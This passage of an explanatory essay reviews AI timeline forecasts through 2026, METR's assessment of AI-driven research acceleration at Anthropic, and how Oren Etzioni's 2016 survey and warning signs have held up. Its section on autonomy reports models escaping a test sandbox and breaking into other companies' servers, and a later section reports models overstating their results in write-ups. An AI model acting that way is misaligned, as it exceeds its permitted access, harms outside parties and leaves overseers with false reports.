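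In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as the median, the date by which the team thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone might give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still think AGI is more likely than not to come after 2028, because the small chances for all the later years add up.

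Then the forecasts lengthened. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *automated coder* was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. They use the term for AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, on the measures they could quantify. The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At that pace, its events would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

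### Time horizons

The AI Futures Project's forecasts at first depended mainly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. (METR also publishes the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter.)

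The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By early 2026 it was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released less than three months before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since METR had few very long tasks and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

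METR has since added harder tasks. On these, public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's original figure of seven months. The faster rate means tenfold growth in a year rather than a little over threefold.

The LEAP panel expected slower progress. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the institute found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

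Forecasting from the trend also requires assuming how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, which nobody knows. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR measures only coding, which AI companies work hardest to improve, so the trend may not hold for other work.

### Two updates in 2026, before the news from Anthropic

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

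The forecasts shortened partly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, and now used four and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based this on his judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him, rather than on a measurement. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

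By August the team had found two more ways to set the finishing line, one from AI companies' revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the second. Its simplest version assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u* today and doubles in this sense every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then

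months to wait = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which give 21 months and a date of May 2028.

The least certain input is today's uplift, *u*. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 on average in April 2026, while a METR study of software developers found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The formula gives the autumn of 2027 if *u* is 4 and the spring of 2029 if it is 1.2.

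All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat reassuring. Their overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070.

### METR's estimate of progress inside Anthropic

The largest revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year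 as in the two years to October 2025.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and notes that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration in progress, and guessed that AI's own help with the research accounted for about 80% of it. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

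METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Its team disagreed on some points, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to messy work that is hard to grade and that older scores might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress. A reader who accepts the 80% is still relying on METR's judgement about documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

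Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which multiply what a given amount of compute achieves. If each contributed half of the old growth rate and compute keeps to its old pace, then doubling the total rate means that methods must improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
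2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that progress goes with the square root of each, then labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. That might put today's figure at about ten.

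Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which she found surprisingly close. She also showed that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI has added about 0.7 to the original pace.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

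The new forecast has two milestones. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly AI that a company would choose over the world's best team of human researchers if it could have only one. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which they gave a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

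It comes close to superintelligence, though Bostrom's definition is somewhat more demanding. If it arrived in 2027, it would fall within the 10-to-25-year range, which six of the 80 AAAI fellows chose.

The team used several methods, and most gave dates in the second half of 2027. Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI can do gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The team's full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median was later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

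This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. If the company's benchmarks overstate what its recent models can do, or its staff overestimate how much the models help them, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, although the same post urges an industry-wide pause. If the companies paused, the milestones would come later, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

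Other close observers gave later dates than the team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of the reactions, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He agrees that dates should move earlier and thinks people should have made much of that change months before, but he worries that some are now overreacting. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of AI research Tadepalli and others rely on, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

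### From AI research to everything else

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind within weeks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) first raises the possibility that AI that automates AI research might still lack what it needs to master other fields, such as data that someone has to collect in hospitals, courts or factories. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings should not change the forecast of anyone who expected progress to stall after that milestone. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm view.

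Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher are directly comparable with the older surveys only if such a system would quickly lead to HLMI or superintelligence, which are different milestones.

He also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company would have good reason to give its researchers more experimental compute if they had become more productive.

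His third argument is about how much AI helps. Anthropic's figure of 12 came from informal polls in which staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speed-up could explain most of METR's result. But on his assumptions, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

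OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

The comparison is useful but not quite fair. GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant, so the answers measure how much newer models add to it rather than how much AI adds to unaided researchers. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than 1.3.

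### What the companies' own data show

Ramez Naam disputes the time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). OpenAI and Google have both released estimates of how long a task their AI can complete in the companies' real work. Naam compares these estimates with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's.

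The gap was wider still for the most advanced models in September 2026. An extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the central real-world estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about nine minutes). OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

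Two things weaken the comparison. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index, not a measurement by METR. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours in November was for the easier standard of 50% success. An 80% standard can also be hard to meet on real work, because if more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model can reach 80%, however capable it is. Naam answers this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two.

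His argument is strongest against forecasts based only on time horizons, as the AI Futures Project's largely were until the summer of 2026. It is weaker against the November update, which relied on the apparent speed-up at Anthropic. But Anthropic has not released comparable data on its everyday work, so outsiders cannot tell whether its models do much better on that work.

Google DeepMind's experience also differed from Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Tadepalli also concludes that help from AI can't yet be what decides the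 race, because DeepMind had caught up with its rivals in public models without an Anthropic-style acceleration.

That evidence has since become less clear. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may describe different months or different measures.

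Some forecasters never predicted a date close to 2027. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how the forecasts of well-known researchers have changed. One of them is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In 2025 Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2045. His forecast, too, leaves out physical work. He argued that progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, so automating the researchers would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion.

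### Who has moved, and by how much

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI, by a set of tests | about 50 years away (around 2020) | about 5 years away (early 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | automated coder | late 2029 (start of 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Lifland | automated coder | early 2032 (start of 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) |
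| Kokotajlo | superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | probably during 2027 (November 2026) |
| LEAP experts | AGI, non-physical work | none | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, non-physical work | none | 2047, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecast for the automated coder about two years earlier in the first eight months of 2026. Measured from April 2025, however, the project has hardly shortened its dates. Its scenario had AI taking over coding early in 2027, its medians then slipped by years, and the November 2026 update brought the forecast roughly back to where it had started. The apparent trend therefore depends on the dates compared, since the forecasts shortened dramatically between January and November 2026 but lengthened between April and December 2025.

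Forecasts have recently changed most sharply for software and AI research, where companies have the most data and machines can check many of the answers. The newest large survey on machines that can do every job, including physical ones, is still from 2023. The LEAP experts gave their dates six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their next answers on AGI will show whether it persuaded anyone who wasn't already watching closely.

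## What has become of the survey and of the people who argued over it?

News outlets used the survey mainly for Etzioni's claim about the threat, and researchers used it for its predicted dates. In February 2020 Etzioni turned to a different kind of evidence, listing warning signs that would show human-level AI was close. At least one has since appeared. He still describes AI as a tool that works for people, but says AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

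### How writers have used the poll

Early news reports, including BioEdge's, repeated Etzioni's conclusion along with his numbers. Brown's report came out the same week as Etzioni's article, more than five weeks before Dafoe and Russell replied, so its readers got only Etzioni's side.

Researchers cared more about the dates. Walsh compared them with Müller and Bostrom's in 2017, and by 2019 AI Impacts had added the poll to its catalogue of AI forecasts. The 20 fellows who said "never" seem to have received the least attention. Dafoe and Russell only subtracted them from the total to get their 75%.

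It is unclear whether Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist and probably the best-known sceptic of AI doom, has ever cited the poll. His recent dispute with Scott Alexander is about something else. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) describes challenging Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but he sent a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In November he followed it with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), about intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality, subjects on which a poll about dates couldn't settle much.

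Etzioni kept arguing against alarm about superintelligence after 2016, sometimes in a milder tone. He opened a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017), by telling the audience that there was no right or wrong answer. He does not mention the poll in his 2020 article on warning signs, in a long conversation at Stanford that October or in an interview early in 2026. Later comments by him on the survey are hard to find, but that doesn't mean he has lost confidence in it.

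### Four warning signs

Etzioni explained the idea behind the warning signs to John Etchemendy, a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He was tired of an argument in which he said superintelligence was a long way off, others said it could come in five years, and nobody could prove anything. He wanted signs that anyone could check. If they appeared, AI was much closer than people had thought, and if not, it was still hypothetical and decades or perhaps centuries away.

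He published the list in an *MIT Technology Review* article titled "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He called the signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's comments between the paragraphs.

| Sign | What Etzioni said would count | Has it appeared by December 2026? |
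|---|---|---|
| Machines that set their own learning problems | An AI decides what to learn, collects and labels the data, and uses feedback to improve | In part |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, including in unusual situations | In part |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of unforeseen cases | In part, but not the whole job |
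| Conversation | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic, with an assistant such as Alexa | Yes |

He left out the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He also left out victories at games such as Go, which he credited to the human engineers.

The conversation sign is the clearest case. Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He wrote that a program that couldn't tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag was hardly poised to take over the world. Today's chatbots handle such questions easily and can discuss almost any subject at length. One reader of the LessWrong post had anticipated this, pointing out that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had already raised the best score on puzzles of this kind from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92%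 for people.

Driving and medicine are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. Etzioni wanted limited self-driving cars on the roads as soon as they reduced accidents, but said the sign would appear only when they drove as well as people in general. AI can take a patient's history and suggest a diagnosis, but that is well short of the doctor he described.

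Etzioni found the first sign the most interesting, and Etchemendy thought it the best of the four. Etzioni argued that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish, chew it and put it in the chicks' mouths. People chose the problem, labelled the data and defined success, and the machine did only the last step. AI agents now do a good deal of that preparation, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI's help. But people still set most of the goals, and Etzioni had in mind a learner that starts from a motive of its own, like a teenager who wants to drive to be independent. His LessWrong critic agreed in 2020 that this sign probably wouldn't appear within ten years. On a strict reading it hasn't, though it looks much closer than either of them expected.

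### Would the signs leave enough time?

Etzioni's case for waiting depended on his claim that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never be allowed to do.

The critic replied that Etzioni had picked signs that would appear only when human-level AI was already near, and that preparation had to begin earlier because it might take many years. Writing in the early weeks of COVID-19, the critic compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak starts to spread. *New article from Oren Etzioni* makes the same objection more gently, suggesting that Etzioni would side with the alarmists if he came to doubt that there would be ample time.

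The conversation sign arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, or soon after. If the AI Futures Project is right that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, the sign will have come about five years earlier. Etzioni never said how long the preparation would take, so it is unclear whether he would consider five years ample.

He did commit himself on another point. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and wrote that Ng was entirely correct "until the canaries start dying". One of the four has died, so by Etzioni's own test he can no longer rely on Ng's remark without qualification. (He could answer that one sign is not enough, since he called the list illustrative.)

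Researchers have also studied the idea of warning signs. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone note that others had used the term before them, and present what they believe is the first detailed method for finding such signs. They call the method a prototype and try it on two cases: AI that could undermine democracy, and progress towards HLMI.

### From narrow savants to power tools

In 2016 Etzioni told Scientific American that his institute wanted to get beyond "narrow savants that can do one thing super well". He used nearly the same phrase in the 2020 article, adding that AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old.

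GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released that year, did not change his mind. Etchemendy asked what he made of it, and Etzioni said it was nowhere near understanding a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He had three reasons:

- **The method was too simple.** GPT-3 calculated which word was likely to come next. Doing that over a huge amount of text did not, in his view, amount to reading it.
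- **The field had been here before.** In the 1950s a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems, and people thought human-level intelligence was around the corner. Expert systems later raised similar hopes.
- **Children need far less data.** A child can hear a word once and start using it.

The first reason has not held up well. The chatbots that followed also began by learning to predict words, though their makers added other kinds of training. Etzioni had said he would begin any serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and within a few years chatbots were doing well on it. Whether they understand what they write is a separate dispute. Etzioni was also more open-minded than his verdict on GPT-3 suggests, because he allowed that machines might become intelligent in their own way, as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

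By the end of 2023 he was openly surprised by how general AI had become. He said on GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft* podcast that AI used to be narrow, with each new application started from scratch, and that the biggest surprise had been the arrival of general tools that people could talk to about anything. This is the nearest he comes to a concession in these later statements. In 2016 he had dismissed AlphaGo's victory on the ground that skill at a narrow task doesn't carry over to others. He was right about AlphaGo, but language models later provided the breadth it lacked. He gave no new date for superintelligence.

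In early 2026 Etzioni spoke to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He had by then co-founded Vercept, a company that makes them. He complained that an agent could save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on an almost identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, adding that it was still some way off. He was also asked about a claim by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species, and he disagreed. "These are still tools," he said. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf."

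He gave no forecast of superintelligence there either. His most recent estimate that is easy to find, from October 2020, was decades or even centuries, provided the warning signs did not appear.

### Autonomy

Etzioni already saw AI as a tool before the survey. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by his university's computer science department, quotes his reply to Musk and Hawking. He argued that the popular fear of AI was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", and he compared expecting an AI to act for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

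Disclosures in July 2026 cast some doubt on that argument. The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during tests of their hacking abilities. The models reached the internet and broke into other companies' servers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed his company's breach to rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an outside partner.

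In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate in which he and Tegmark, an MIT physicist, split over the OpenAI case in much the same way. One saw rogue AI and the other saw human error. Etzioni presumably argued for human error, which would fit what he has said since 2014.

Both explanations can be true. Someone may have left a gap in the sandbox, and the agents still went through it. They didn't need purposes of their own to do so, because their testers had given them hacking tasks. This is closer to Russell's worry that a machine will pursue the goal people gave it by means they never wanted than to a calculator with a will of its own, and Etzioni's 2014 argument doesn't address that worry.

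Etzioni and Tegmark have not always been presented as opponents. They appeared together on the Seattle radio station KUOW, probably in September 2017, as two experts with a more optimistic view of intelligent machines. Etzioni said that people were afraid and shouldn't be, and Tegmark wanted more attention to the upside. Both worried about AI weapons, especially in the hands of dictators.

### Regulation

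In October 2026 they still agreed on two things. Neither trusted AI companies to regulate themselves, and both wanted an AI system to have no more access than its job requires. Limiting access in this way is an old rule of computer security. Someone who blames people for the breakout can support it because people decide what an AI can reach, and so can someone who fears rogue AI.

This was probably not a conversion. AI2's list of press pieces by or about Oren Etzioni includes "Why Regulating AI Is A Mistake" (Forbes, January 2017) and "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" (The New York Times, September 2017), so his name was attached to both sides of the question within a year of his article on the poll. In the Stanford conversation, he also wanted clear human responsibility when a partly self-driving car crashes. The driver would answer for misusing the car and the manufacturer for any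 failure to work as specified.

Etzioni's list of pressing problems has changed little. In 2016 he said that talk of superintelligence distracted from real issues, including jobs. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and shrinking the tax base that pays for the safety net, but he thinks two of Gates's three remedies would fail. He is also concerned about faked images and video, and founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built tools to detect them before the 2024 elections. He told GeekWire that thousands of AI agents might flood local races with fakes next time.

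### Russell and Dafoe

Russell has continued to argue that the work must start long before superintelligence arrives, most fully in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In October 2025 he signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Like his reply to Etzioni, the statement doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive.

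Dafoe went from academic work on AI governance to Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI. He also co-authored the 2019 survey led by Zhang, which gathered more of the data Etzioni had asked for. His survey papers report other people's forecasts, not his own, and there is no recent statement from him on timing to compare with Russell's.

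## Which of the 2016 predictions can be checked by now?

Only one of the four answers on Etzioni's form, "in the next 10 years", can be checked so far. That period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, so all 80 fellows were right not to choose it, though that was an easy prediction. The Grace survey, which researchers answered two months later, is a better test because it asked about 32 narrow milestones. AI learned to write and translate about when those researchers expected, or somewhat sooner. It could do research mathematics more than 30 years earlier than they expected, but it is behind their forecast for folding laundry.

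### The closed box

Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that fell well short in a few large fields would not qualify, however good it was elsewhere. The definition covers only intellect, so a machine could qualify even if robots were still clumsy.

AI has come closest to the best human brains in scientific creativity, at least in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. It scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, and Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Because the contestants are school students, the result doesn't show that AI matches the best human brains.

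A harder test came in February 2026, a few weeks before the ten-year period ended. A group of leading mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, called First Proof, and withheld the solutions. When they tried the problems on AI models, the models produced a confident-sounding proof for each, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), published on 16 March, still placed superintelligent AI that could supply any proof in a far-off future.

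By December that picture was badly out of date. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems, each for under $2,000, that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid for without success. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, each solving a well-known open problem. Several settled questions that Häggström, a mathematician, had tried and failed to answer decades earlier.

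In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at a dinner the night before the news, someone asked whether such a proof was still several years away. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, with a slightly weaker bound (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

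Some of this work is plainly original. One of OpenAI's October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* and adds that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Two days later, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the results, though he expected some once mathematicians had absorbed the ideas.

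AI has shown less creativity in AI research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. This was only one task, but it suggests that skill at finding proofs, which a computer can check, doesn't guarantee skill at choosing experiments.

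There is no agreed test of general wisdom, but forecasting may be the closest thing to it that anyone scores, since it takes judgement about politics, economics and people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a gap of 20 points a year earlier. Machines have caught up with very good human forecasters, but the definition of superintelligence requires them to be much better.

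There is even less evidence on social skills. The nearest item in the Grace survey is telephone banking, which a machine had to do as well as people and "without annoying customers more than humans". Researchers expected this by 2024. Levermore (2023), who checked all the milestones for the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged in February 2023 that it had not yet happened. Fluent conversation alone would not show that chatbots outclass the best human negotiators or teachers.

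At least one writer says AI has begun to meet the definition. On 20 May 2026, after an OpenAI model solved a problem that had defeated human experts, The Memo's *First ASI indicators achieved* (2026) announced that "we've entered ASI territory", meaning artificial superintelligence. The newsletter's test was whether a system could outthink the brightest people on problems they couldn't solve. Bostrom's definition requires a system to outthink them in practically every field, and the newsletter put the "truly transformative" systems in the future. The announcement also came two months after the survey's ten-year window closed.

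Even people who expect superintelligence very soon agree that it has not arrived. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a November report on experts who had changed their minds, puts it as early as 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo also expected it in 2027. Superintelligence would therefore not have arrived within the survey's ten-year period even if that period had ended in December instead of March.

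The fellows deserve little credit for this, because almost any sensible forecast would have passed. A sceptic who gave superintelligence no chance of arriving by March 2026 would have done only slightly better than a moderate who gave it 11%, the chance of HLMI within ten years on the curve fitted earlier to the Grace survey. The sceptic gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% and the moderate gave it 89%, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1/0.89, or about 1.12.

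### Ten milestones from the Grace survey

According to AI Impacts, a task counted as feasible in the Grace survey once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The predicted year in the table is when the researchers' average forecast gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible. "About" marks a judgement based on what the chatbots of the time could do.

| Milestone | Even-odds year predicted in 2016 | Year reached |
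|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | not by November 2026 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | by early 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | by early 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | about 2024 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | no known success |
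| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | about 2023 |
| Do a shop assistant's job better and more cheaply | 2031 | not yet |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | no known success |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, for the proofs |

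AI has managed six of the tasks, all of them when predicted or earlier. The two overdue tasks, laundry and LEGO, both need a robot.

The largest errors by far were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The best student scored 90. The model might have seen some of the questions, which were almost a year old by then. But the proofs of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can now match the best students, about 25 years earlier than forecast.

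AI began doing mathematical research about 33 years earlier than forecast, although the full milestone included "generating the theorems to prove", and people had posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026. According to Levermore, the median respondent among those asked to name years gave this milestone a 10% chance within ten years, or by 2026. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. The researchers correctly expected AI to win student contests before it did research, but they expected a gap of about ten years, and it was about one.

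By contrast, machines will be about five years late in folding laundry if Ege Erdil is right. In Patel's debate, he predicted that by next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. The survey's other robot task, beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres in a city, had an even-odds year of 2028, so it can't be late yet.

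Roboticists have long known that tasks people find easy, such as handling cloth, can be harder to automate than tasks people find difficult. They call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. Part of the reason may be that the internet holds a vast amount of text, code and mathematics to learn from, but no comparable data on how cloth feels. Yet many of the researchers seem to have ranked the tasks roughly by how hard they are for people.

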